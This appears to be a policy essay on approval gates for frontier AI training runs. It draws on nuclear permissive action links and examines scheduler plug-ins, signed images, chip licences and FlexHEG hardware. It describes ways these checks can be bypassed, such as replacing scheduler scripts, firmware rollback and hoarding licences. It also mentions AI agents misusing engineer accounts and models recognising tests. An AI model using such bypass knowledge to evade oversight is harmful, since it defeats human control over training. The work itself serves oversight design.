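Jason Matheny, a former White House national security official, said that "we need to find effectively the permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. Klyman and Piliero (2024) quote him in *AI and the A-bomb* but conclude that nuclear weapons and AI are more different than alike. They also write that the United States shared permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, but Bellovin reports that the Soviets turned the offer down, which weakens the precedent for sharing.

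Klyman and Piliero compare nuclear weapons with AI in general. Assessing these precedents for approval gates requires a narrower comparison, between unlocking a weapon and starting a training run.

### The weapon and the factory

A PAL controls the use of a finished weapon. A gate on training would control whether anyone can make a dangerous model, so its closest nuclear counterpart is control over the production of bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero see a similarity between the two technologies because both need scarce physical inputs. But governments control nuclear production mainly through inspection, which relies on a distinction between civilian and weapons work that AI lacks. A power station does not need bomb-grade uranium, so a country that makes some while claiming to want only electricity reveals that it has another purpose. The computing for a model that helps chemists find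 medicines looks the same as the computing for one that helps a terrorist make neurotoxins, and one model may do both.

Supporters of a gate still have a good reason to restrict training, even though this is like locking the factory rather than the bomb. A trained model is a file, and a lock on the chips that produced it does not restrict the copies. Barnett argues that containing a dangerous model would mean monitoring even the small clusters that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. A gate that wrongly approves a run therefore offers no protection once someone has copied the model, whereas a good PAL still protects a bomb after it is stolen.

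A more damaging difference is that chips are in constant use. Nuclear weapons spend decades in storage, so a PAL can leave them disabled until somebody enters the code. The owner of an AI cluster may use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a model in the afternoon, and a device that kept the chips off until someone gave approval would stop both. The gate therefore has to recognize training and measure its size. PAL designers never faced this problem, because a bomb has only one use. Their success is evidence that engineers can build a lock that opens only for a valid code, but not that they can build one that identifies which jobs to block.

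Private ownership is more of a political obstacle than a technical one. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Kennedy could order locks for American nuclear weapons with only his signature, but a lock on private chips requires either a new law or the manufacturer's cooperation. The chips' owners may also profit from removing the lock.

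### Where a run begins and ends

Unlocking a bomb happens at a definite moment, whereas training is a long series of jobs. Large clusters break down so often that the software regularly saves the partly trained model and restarts from the last copy after a failure. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to about 16,000 chips. At that rate the 29-day example run would restart about 225 times, and probably more often with 100,000 chips.

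If every restart of a training run needed new signatures, the key holders would be woken several times a night. They would soon let software sign for them automatically, and no person would be approving the restarts. One signature could instead cover every restart of the same training program, up to the approved 10^26 FLOP. The chips would have to preserve the running total of FLOP through each restart, or the developer could reset it by cutting the power.

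Smaller training jobs after the main run matter too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data) with one chip and $200. A gate on large runs would not have covered this work.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, says that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, creates a model's abilities, and that later work mostly draws them out. That would favour an approval gate on pretraining alone. But the essay concedes that new methods can blur the stages. It also says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, brought a drastic increase in ability that does not show up in OpenAI's main measure of pretraining.

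An approval gate could avoid having to define where a training run begins and ends by counting computing per model instead of per job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips with FlexHEG units that would let states make verifiable claims about the total computing used for a particular model, so ten small jobs on one model would count together. The unclear boundaries of training make a gate harder to design, but not unworkable.

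### One code or several people

Sastry and colleagues justify requiring several signatures by pointing to PALs, which they describe as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon. That description merges two controls, because a PAL opens for anyone who has the code, while the two-person rule requires a second person. The confusion is understandable, since Agnew's early version used a divided code. But dividing the code was a decision about who should know it, and the lock would have opened for anyone who learned both halves.

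The proposal borrows its enforcement from the PAL, since the chips would not start work without valid authorization, even if the people on site wanted them to. It borrows little from the two-person rule beyond the number of people, because that rule depends on each person watching the other. A regulator who signs a request from another city does not watch anyone, and nobody has to watch the run after the last signature.

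The extra people would also have a different purpose. Two technicians in the same air force normally want the same outcome, and each is there in case the other makes a mistake or turns out to be a traitor. Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing control among regulators, independent auditors or an international body, who might disagree about whether the run should happen. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a similar bargain between two imaginary laboratories that worry about the risks the other will take with a new technology, so each gives the other some control over how it uses that technology. The simplest version is a computer that will not run a program until several users have entered their passwords.

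The best nuclear precedent for a mutual veto over AI training is the "dual-key" arrangement, rather than the PAL or the two-person rule. The United States stationed Thor missiles in Britain under this arrangement between 1958 and 1963. A British officer's key controlled the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent the missile's use. The two governments were close allies with a common enemy, which makes theirs an easier case than two rival laboratories or the United States and China.

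### Checking an order and judging a risk

Missile officers check a launch order by comparing its code with the one in their safe, and they do not consider whether the war is a good idea. Whoever signs for a training run would have to check that the request is genuine and also decide whether the run should go ahead. Nuclear procedures are a good guide to the first task but offer almost no guidance on the second, since nobody reviews the president's decision.

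The decision may also concern a danger that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's essay measures progress in pretraining by log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

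If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model as if it were choosing among 2.1. The essay expects more "transformative capabilities" at a score of around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 2.0 tokens. It does not predict what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". So a signer could know the size of the next run, its code and even its likely score without knowing what the model would be able to do.

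Barnett's definition of danger makes the decision even harder. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified into either kind. A signer who used this standard would also have to judge the model's possible successors. Barnett warns that the danger may be less obvious in models that automate AI research than in models that can do harm directly.

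Close access to a developer reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. In autumn 2026 METR's evaluators, who had access to interviews and test scores for unreleased models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported their finding that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

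A key holder would probably need to see evidence of that kind before signing, but a developer would be reluctant to share it with a rival company or a foreign government. Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it. Such a proof could show that a run will use no more than 10^26 FLOP, but not that the resulting model will be safe.

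The signers' task would be more like a launch officer's if a review board with time and expertise judged the run, and the signers checked only that the request matched what the board had approved. Nuclear practice would then be a reasonable model for the signers, but the board would have more in common with the committees that review dangerous biology. Klyman and Piliero make that comparison for models that companies want to deploy, and mention gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

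Part of the decision could also wait until there is a model to test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that require regular tests during training and stop the run if the model exceeds a capability threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree not to cross a log-perplexity limit until they have reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing.

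Both proposals replace a judgment with a measurement, so they depend on how good the measurement is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that even a narrow idea of safety, avoiding loss of control over AI, is "somewhat nebulous". Researchers would have to make it technically precise before hardware could enforce it automatically. Log-perplexity is precise, but companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Tests for dangerous abilities are more relevant, but OpenAI writes in its essay that it expects models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

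### How much attention each request gets

No American crew has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a real order to unlock one would have everyone's full attention. Requests to approve training runs could become routine. If a licensing office had 20 reviewers who each spent 1,600 hours a year on requests, and four signers had to reach independent views of every request, each signer would have less time per request as the number of requests grew.

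| Requests a year | Review time per request | Time for each signer's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 640 hours | 160 hours |
| 500 | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| 5,000 | 6.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 50,000 | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |

With 50 requests a year, each signer's staff could spend four working weeks on a run, but with 50,000 they could do little more than confirm that the fingerprints matched. They would in effect be authenticating requests, as launch officers do. But launch officers rely on someone else having decided to launch, and nobody would have made an equivalent decision about the training run.

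Requests for approval could multiply because AI now does much of the work that leads to them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measured how much of the company's research its model Claude was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

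According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude investigate how its staff and agents carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator rate how automated each one was. Because Claude did the grading, the exact percentage deserves some caution, though METR's outside assessment also found that research had sped up.

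Anthropic's figures on supervision are more useful for thinking about an approval gate. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach a human.

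These figures are not counts of training runs, and most of the decisions were probably minor. But if one in 100,000 of the August decisions had been a request to start a training job that needed approval, the office would have received 10,000 requests that month. It would have had about 16 minutes for each, or four minutes per signer. Anthropic handles a much larger volume by having software do nearly all the checking. A licensing office could do the same, but a run checked only by software would not have the "explicit human approval" that the scientists in Beijing asked for.

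### When the gate refuses a safe run

For a training gate, the always/never requirement would mean that every run that deserves approval can start and no other run can. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 requests a year are dangerous, and that the signers refuse 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly refuse 2% of the safe ones. In an average year they would stop 4.5 dangerous runs and about 100 safe ones, and a dangerous run would get through about every two years.

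Better equipment can sometimes make a nuclear weapon both more likely to work when authorised and less likely to detonate without authorisation. Signers judging a training run on ambiguous evidence usually have to trade one kind of error for the other, because a stricter standard stops more dangerous runs but also refuses more safe ones. Adding vetoes has the same effect. If six parties each had a veto and each wrongly refused 2% of safe runs, independently of the others, about 11% of safe runs would be refused. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that in other fields, giving many parties a veto has blocked progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

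Wrongly blocking a training run usually does less harm than wrongly locking a nuclear weapon. A commander whose weapons stay locked during an attack may lose the war, while a wrongly refused developer mostly loses time. A training gate can therefore be much less reliable than a permissive action link (PAL) at letting authorised users proceed, so in this respect the gate is easier to justify.

The main exception is training that would make a model safer. If a developer found that a widely used model was helping people build weapons, the fix might require more training, and slow approval would leave the dangerous version in use. A gate with a high computing threshold would seldom cause this problem. According to IT之家, Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing the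 company used for AI research and development.

### Gating only the largest runs

Supporters of a gate would apply it only to very large runs, which answers much of the objection about volume. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, and that a 10^26 FLOP run cost at least $100 million in early 2024. The calculation in their footnote is for a run one-fifth that size, so $500 million would have been closer. Either price is too high for universities and nearly all start-ups.

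The supply of chips also limits the number of requests. Fifty runs a year of the example's size would keep about 400,000 chips busy all year, and 5,000 runs would need about 40 million. AI agents could propose any number of large runs, but the companies using them would have to choose a few.

That limit weakens if regulators have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. If the threshold fell by the factor of 3 to 60 a year that Barnett cites, the chips that could do 50 threshold-sized runs this year could do between 450 and 180,000 a year two years later. The imaginary office could still spend about 71 hours on each of 450 requests, but only 11 minutes on each of 180,000. These run counts are upper limits, because developers would not spend all their chips on the smallest runs that needed approval.

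Whether the threshold has to fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, a regulator can keep the threshold near the size of the largest current runs. Sastry and colleagues expect that a few developers will continue to build the most capable models as long as larger runs remain worthwhile. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to train, whoever is in the lead. The 2023 executive order addressed this kind of danger with a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, set at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. A gate could use a similar exception, but it would bring many more requests from biologists whose work is harmless.

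## Whether job schedulers could refuse an unsigned training run

Every job on a shared cluster already passes through software that can reject it, so a developer could build an approval gate without waiting for new chips. Many supercomputers use Slurm for this, while companies mostly use Kubernetes, another common system, for online services. Nvidia bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025 and says developers of large AI models manage their training with Slurm, according to Evertiq's *NVIDIA acquires Slurm developer SchedMD* (2025). The leading maker of AI chips therefore also maintains a scheduler that could check for approval before a training run starts. But Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open-source, so anyone who runs it could remove the check.

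### From a request to running chips

Researchers usually request machines on a Slurm cluster by submitting a short script. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* explains that a central controller queues these requests and assigns machines to jobs in order of priority.

Administrators can add their own rules to check jobs before they reach the queue. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* explains that the controller passes each request to the site's plug-in, whatever command the researcher typed, and that the plug-in can record, change or reject it. One sample rule rejects any job that does not state a number of machines. The same plug-in could reject large jobs that lack valid signatures. The controller also calls the plug-in when somebody changes a job, so an engineer could not get around this rule by submitting a job for 100 chips and then raising the number to 100,000.

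Kubernetes runs programs in containers. A container is a running copy of an image, which is a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. When a user asks to start a container, a central server confirms the user's identity and permissions, then passes the request to a series of checks called admission controllers. If any of them rejects the request, the server refuses it entirely, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

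Neither Slurm nor Kubernetes can hold a job request open while a person reviews it. Slurm runs one copy of the plug-in script at a time, and most of the controller's other work waits until it finishes. Kubernetes gives an outside checking service ten seconds to answer by default, and 30 at most, according to *Dynamic Admission Control*. People would therefore have to sign before the researcher submits the job, so that the software only has to do a quick check of the signatures.

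Slurm's check can miss the program that a job will run. A researcher can request machines without naming a program, then type in commands once they are assigned; SchedMD's guide has an example with 1,024 machines. A submitted script may also only point to a program file on shared storage, which someone could replace while the job waits. A gate on Slurm would have to forbid large requests that don't name a program, and check the program again when it starts. Kubernetes makes the program easier to check because a request can identify a container image by a fingerprint of its contents.

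### Companies that already block unsigned software

Google (2019) described Binary Authorization for Borg, which confirms that production software has been properly reviewed before it runs on Borg, the company's internal cluster system. Google uses this check to protect users' data from its own staff. Its definition of insider risk also includes an attacker who has stolen an employee's credentials, so a valid account is not enough to get software through. An AI agent working through an engineer's account poses the same problem.

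Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes Borg clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. At eight chips per machine, a common arrangement, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 machines, so its size should not prevent a scheduler from refusing unsigned runs.

The code review behind Google's check partly resembles the nuclear two-person rule. A second person examines a change before it takes effect, and Google's book on secure systems calls this review a form of multi-party authorization. The reviewer, like the second technician working on a nuclear weapon, has to know enough to notice a mistake.

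Other companies can buy or build the same kind of control. Google Cloud sells a service that lets a customer choose who must approve a container image, and blocks any image that breaks the customer's policy. An approver can be a person who signs by hand. Shopify, an e-commerce company, prevents containers from starting if their images lack the required signatures. Its signing tool, Voucher, runs automatic security tests and signs the images that pass, so an image can be signed without a person reviewing it. Block, the payments company behind Square, checks where images came from and wanted the check to be invisible to developers who followed the rules.

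These checks establish that the company trusts a program, but they would not distinguish an approved training program running on 100 chips for an hour from the same program running on 100,000 chips for a month. A gate on training therefore has to require approval for the run as well as the program.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has publicly described a signed gate on training. OpenAI's rules letting senior leaders veto a run come close, but the published account does not mention a check in the cluster. A developer could have such a gate without publicizing it, because companies rarely explain in detail how they run their clusters.

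### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the example run, which needs 10^26 FLOP, builds a gate mostly from existing Slurm features. A researcher, or an AI agent working for them, first writes a request.

| Item in the request | Example | What the cluster checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Fingerprint of the image | The job runs that image and no other |
| Data list | Fingerprint of the list | The job loads only files whose fingerprints are on the list |
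| Chip count | 100,000 | The job asks for no more |
| FLOP budget | 10^26 | Earlier jobs under this request have not used it up |
| Expiry | 45 days after signing | The date has not passed |

Two people who understand the work each read the request and compute its fingerprint on their own computers, because a fingerprint supplied by the requester might belong to a different file from the one they read. Each then signs with a key on a small device that must be touched to work, which an AI agent could not do even if it had written the whole request.

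The researcher then submits the job with the request and both signatures. The plug-in checks that the signatures come from two different people on its list, that neither is the requester, and that the job matches the request. If a check fails, the plug-in rejects the job and returns an error giving the reason. Otherwise the job joins the queue.

The budget is harder to enforce because Slurm measures use in chip-minutes, not FLOP. The example run's 69 million chip-hours come to about 4.2 billion chip-minutes, assuming the chips reach 40% of their top speed. If engineers tuned the program to reach 50%, the same allowance would yield 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. To guarantee that no run exceeded the FLOP budget, the limit would have to assume full speed, which gives about 1.7 billion chip-minutes. A compliant run at 40% would then stop after less than 12 days with 40% of its training done. It would be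 simpler for the signers to approve the 4.2 billion chip-minutes, knowing that they could yield at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes a limit that covers all of a group's past, present and future jobs. When the group reaches it, Slurm stops the running jobs and starts no new ones. To use this limit as an approval gate, the administrator would create a group for each signed request.

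Slurm normally lets recorded usage fade, however, so that heavy users get another turn. If half of it faded every seven days, the total for 100,000 busy chips would level off at about 1.5 billion chip-minutes, and the run would never reach its limit. Administrators can and should turn the fading off for these budgets.

Slurm may also let jobs keep running after their budget is spent. In *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* (2023), a post on the Slurm users' mailing list, Hoot Thompson reported that the usage total changed only when a job ended, so running jobs continued past the limit. This was one user's test and may not apply to current versions. The developer could limit the overrun to a day, or about 3.5%, by dividing the run into one-day jobs, each continuing from the last.

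Signers may also want to withdraw their approval during a run. Deleting the group's account would stop the run, because Slurm immediately cancels every job that belongs to it. Lowering the budget would not stop it, since Slurm, according to SchedMD, does not cancel running jobs to meet a reduced limit.

Researchers also run many small experiments that nobody needs to approve. Slurm can cap the number of chips that a group uses at one time, so the developer could limit unsigned jobs to a combined total of, say, 10,000 chips. Someone who split a 10^26 FLOP run into small unsigned jobs would then need at least 289 days to finish it. The cap has to cover every way of requesting chips, because Slurm does not enforce a cap on one model of chip when a user requests chips without naming the model, as SchedMD warns.

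If the scheduler capped the size of unsigned jobs, it wouldn't have to recognize training, which is a serious difficulty when the same chips also serve customers. The program that answers customers' questions could have a standing approval tied to its fingerprint, and any other large job would need signatures.

### Crashes, changed settings and resumed models

The original signatures can cover every restart after a crash, and Slurm adds the chip-minutes to the same total. But the budget has to allow for work the cluster has to repeat. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the example run would restart about 225 times. If the software saved the model every 30 minutes, each crash would lose 15 minutes of work on average, or about 56 hours in total. A budget with no margin would run out with roughly 8% of the training still to do.

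Changes to settings are harder to handle. Engineers sometimes adjust a training run in progress, for example by reducing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Requiring signers to approve every setting would make a small correction at night wait for two people, while leaving settings out of the approval would let an engineer alter the run substantially without asking anyone. The request could state which settings may change and by how much, and the plug-in could reject anything outside those ranges. New code or data would need a new signature, but the developer could amend the old request and keep its total, so that fixing a bug would not provide a second budget.

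Slurm would treat a job that resumes training from a saved model as a new job, even if the model had already been trained for months. To count computation per model, as the FlexHEG proposal for chips would, the scheduler could keep a register of each saved model's fingerprint and the total FLOP used to train it. It could then start a resumed job's count at that total.

A developer could defeat the register by changing a single parameter in a saved model, because the file would then have a new fingerprint and no history. The safest rule would be to let unsigned jobs load only registered models. This would be a nuisance for researchers who download openly released models, though they would need to register each one only once. The rule also depends on the cluster's storage blocking any job from opening a saved model it has not declared.

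### Who can turn the check off

The owner of the cluster appoints the people who administer the scheduler. Kubernetes' documentation states that only the cluster's administrator can configure the admission controllers, and a single setting turns one off. Slurm's controller tries to reload the plug-in script for each new job. If somebody deletes the script, the controller keeps using the last working version, but if an administrator replaces it with one that approves everything, the next job goes through unchecked.

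An administrator could also bypass the scheduler. SchedMD notes that some parallel programs start their work through remote logins between machines, outside Slurm's monitoring or control. Anyone who can log in to the machines directly can start a program the same way.

A job scheduler that refuses unsigned training runs would bind employees and AI agents without administrative rights, but not the company itself. Where a company gives its head of safety a veto, the scheduler would stop an impatient team from starting a vetoed run, and it would stop an AI agent from training a successor through an engineer's account. It would fail if the chief executive told the administrators to remove the check, because the company controls both the chips and the lock. With permissive action links, by contrast, allied pilots carrying American bombs did not have the code.

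Agents that help maintain the cluster are a harder case, because their job may require rights that would let them remove the gate. A recent Kubernetes feature, *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, reduces this risk by loading rules from files on the server's own disk when it starts. Such a rule can protect the other rules, and nobody can remove it through the server's normal interface (Kubernetes, 2026), so an agent with a stolen administrator password would also need access to the disk. The feature is at an early test stage and off by default. A developer could also require two people to approve any change to the gate itself, as Google does for changes to its code.

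### Moving the check out of the owner's hands

An outside key holder, such as an auditor, could be one of the two required signers. Two employees could then no longer approve a run on their own, and the auditor would learn of every request. Kubernetes also lets the checking service run outside the cluster, so the auditor could operate the check as well as sign. By default the server rejects a job if it cannot reach the service. This is the right choice for a gate, but an outage could halt training. The example run would restart about every three hours, so it would probably stop soon after the service failed and stay stopped until the service returned. Signatures that the cluster can check by itself would avoid this dependence on the service.

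The company could still disconnect the auditor. If requests stopped while the cluster was still drawing full power, the auditor would know that something was wrong, but the arrangement would then serve as an approval record rather than a gate.

A cloud provider is better placed to enforce approval when the developer rents its chips. The developer may run its own scheduler on the rented machines, but the provider decides how many machines the developer gets, how they connect, and when the rental ends. The provider could refuse to supply 100,000 connected chips without a signed request and switch them off when the approved time ran out, and the developer's administrators could not overrule it.

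The provider could check the chip count and hours in a request without looking inside the customer's machines, but it would have trouble confirming the code and data, because that would mean inspecting some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

A provider that refused the example run would also give up about $139 million, at $2 per chip-hour, and might lose the customer to a less careful competitor. A law would probably have to make every large provider responsible for checking. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but a report would not have stopped the training.

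Even a universal rule would leave gaps. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also train their own models, so they would be the gatekeepers for their own runs. A developer could also rent from several providers at once. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods for training across distant sites will allow clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips to carry out a large run together. Twenty such clusters would match the example cluster, and if each belonged to a different provider, none would see more than a twentieth of the run. To detect it, providers would have to share records of their customers' use or rely on a common office to add it up.

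The remaining option is to let outsiders verify the scheduler. The machine that runs it could produce an attestation of its loaded software, which an inspector could compare with the approved version of the scheduler, the plug-in and the list of signers. If an administrator replaced the script, the attestation would change. Scher and Thiergart describe a related use of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can run only code both sides have approved. However, they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments.

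An honest statement from the scheduler's machine would not show that the other 12,500 machines took jobs only from that scheduler. The owner could disconnect half of them and run an unsigned job there under a second, uninspected scheduler. To prevent this, each machine would have to refuse work from any source except the inspected scheduler and be able to prove that it did. A more direct method would be to put the check in the AI chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses operating licences as one way to do this.

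## Whether chips could refuse an unsigned training run

A scheduler that refuses unsigned jobs works only while the cluster's owner leaves it in place. A check built into the chip would move with it and would still work if the owner replaced all the surrounding software. The simplest version is offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a licence signed by a regulator. Engineers already know how to make most of the parts. But a simple licence controls only whether a chip runs, which is not enough for a gate on training that has to control what thousands of chips do together.

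### How a chip would check its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

A licence in this design is a small file. It names one chip by its identity number, carries a serial number of its own, and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

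1. At startup the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses to start if the signature is wrong.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports the problem and refuses to compute.
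4. If one passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the licence's cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip subtracts cycles as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

The regulator never needs a connection to the chip, because an owner could request licences by email and carry them by hand into a data centre with no internet access.

A regulator could instead send chips a command to stop, but the owner controls every cable into the building and could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats a permission that expires unless renewed as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner cannot get a renewal by blocking messages.

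Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles. Nvidia's older A100 chip runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, so one licence would last about eight days. If the chips in the 29-day example run had the same clock speed, each would need four licences, and the cluster would need 400,000. Computers could sign that many quickly, but nobody could read them all, so any human judgment would have to come earlier, when the regulator decided whether the owner should have licences.

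### Old firmware, used licences and saved time

An owner who wants to bypass the lock could try to restore the chip to an earlier state, so the design needs some memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

Firmware is the most obvious target. A chip that checks only the signature accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed, including versions from before the licence check existed, so an owner could reinstall an old version that runs without a licence. Manufacturers prevent this with rollback protection. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept in memory whose value can only increase, such as a row of microscopic fuses that cannot be restored once blown. Raising that number locks out every earlier version.

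On chips already in use, the protection would work only after the owner installed the new firmware and raised the number, and the regulator would want a signed attestation of this from the chip. If a later release had a flaw that let owners skip the licence check, they could do so on any chip that still accepted that release.

Licences also need protection against reuse. An owner might copy a chip's memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, erasing the record that the licence had been used. Petrie suggests recording each licence in spare fuses, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last 50 years with six-month licences but less than two years with weekly ones. Stopping a 29-day run would require short licences, which would use up the fuses sooner.

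A chip without spare fuses could produce a random number at each startup and wait for a reply containing that number, signed by the regulator. An old reply would not match the new number, so the chip would not have to remember past licences. The owner would have to contact the regulator every time a chip restarted.

Foster wants licences that expire on a date, so the chip would also need a clock that runs without power and that the owner cannot set back. Petrie's allowance of cycles needs no such clock because every AI chip can already count its cycles. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an owner could leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. Someone who hoarded 28 days of licences for 100,000 chips could finish all but the last day of the example run after the regulator had stopped issuing them. To limit hoarding,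 the regulator could require proof that a chip had used its previous licence before issuing the next.

Power failures make licensing harder. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, because preserving it would require a more flexible kind of secure memory. Owners of large clusters would reasonably ask for spare licences to cover breakdowns, and a dishonest owner could hoard them.

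### What Nvidia's H100 already has

Petrie says licensing is worth attempting only if a chip can check its firmware, reject old versions, and keep its identity number and licence records in memory that is hard to alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes a separate security component that checks the firmware before the chip starts, prevents a return to old versions, and can cancel keys. Preventing a return to old versions requires secure memory, so Petrie concluded that the H100 seemed to have all the essential features. He inferred this from the public brief, not from tests on a chip.

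The H100 had no firmware that checked for licences, and only Nvidia could supply it, because the chip rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed. It was also unclear whether the chip had enough spare secure memory to record used licences. Petrie's design adds no protection against hardware tampering. He accepted this weakness because such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

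Petrie roughly estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the firmware would reach new and existing chips within a year, and a more secure hardware version would follow in two to four years. He was optimistic partly because the lock would not have to recognize what a chip was doing, a harder task that Nvidia had attempted in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips.

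More than two years after Petrie's paper, the tracking software that Nvidia is imposing on some foreign customers still cannot stop a chip from running. This does not show that his engineering estimate was wrong, because no law has required Nvidia to develop that ability.

### The example run as a licence budget

Suppose every chip in the example cluster has Petrie's lock, and the regulator approves the 29-day run. The run needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 694 hours on each of the 100,000 chips. At the A100's clock speed, 694 hours is about 3.5 × 10^15 cycles. The regulator signs one licence for that many cycles for each chip, and each chip stops when it has used up its licence.

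The licences would limit how long the chips worked but not what they did, because the meter counts clock ticks regardless of what the chip is computing. The developer could spend a month training the model it had described, training a different one, or answering customers' questions.

A licence for ordinary business would be even less useful for controlling training. A company that used 100,000 chips to answer questions all year would need licences for 876 million chip-hours. It could complete the example run with 8% of those hours, by using all its chips for a month or about 8,000 chips for a year, without exceeding its licensed total.

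The regulator could not set a budget large enough for customer service but too small for training, because a service with only 10,000 chips uses about 88 million chip-hours a year, more than the example run. Counting FLOP instead of cycles would not help, because training and answering questions both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

The main visible difference between training a model and using it to answer questions is how the chips communicate. In a large training run, all the chips constantly exchange corrections to a shared model. To answer a question, a group of chips needs a copy of the finished model and the customer's text, and has little reason to exchange data with other groups. Petrie and Aarne note that a single chip in a training run may appear to be doing standard multiplication, so they want a device that can monitor the traffic between chips.

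Reinforcement learning makes the difference between training a model and using it less clear. During much of the process, the model attempts tasks, which involves the same kind of computing as answering customers. Only the later step, when software uses the results to change the model, is distinctively training. A lock that measured chip-hours could not distinguish between the two steps.

### A second processor that watches the traffic

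The FlexHEG design adds a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and puts both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data entering or leaving the chip passes through an interlock, a unit that the guarantee processor controls. The interlock can inspect, encrypt and block this traffic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the processor could refuse particular kinds of training unless an authority had signed for that specific run. This would be an approval gate on training, and two mechanisms that Petrie and Aarne describe could provide much of what it requires.

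One mechanism controls which chips can work together. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then requests permission from an outside authority to communicate with the chips on its list. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed certificate and those chips' public keys. The processor creates a new key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved chips, so no other chip can read the data. The 100,000 chips in the example run could not combine their work until the authority gave permission. Petrie and Aarne also describe a decentralized version that would need no approval, in which the chips look up one another's keys in a local table.

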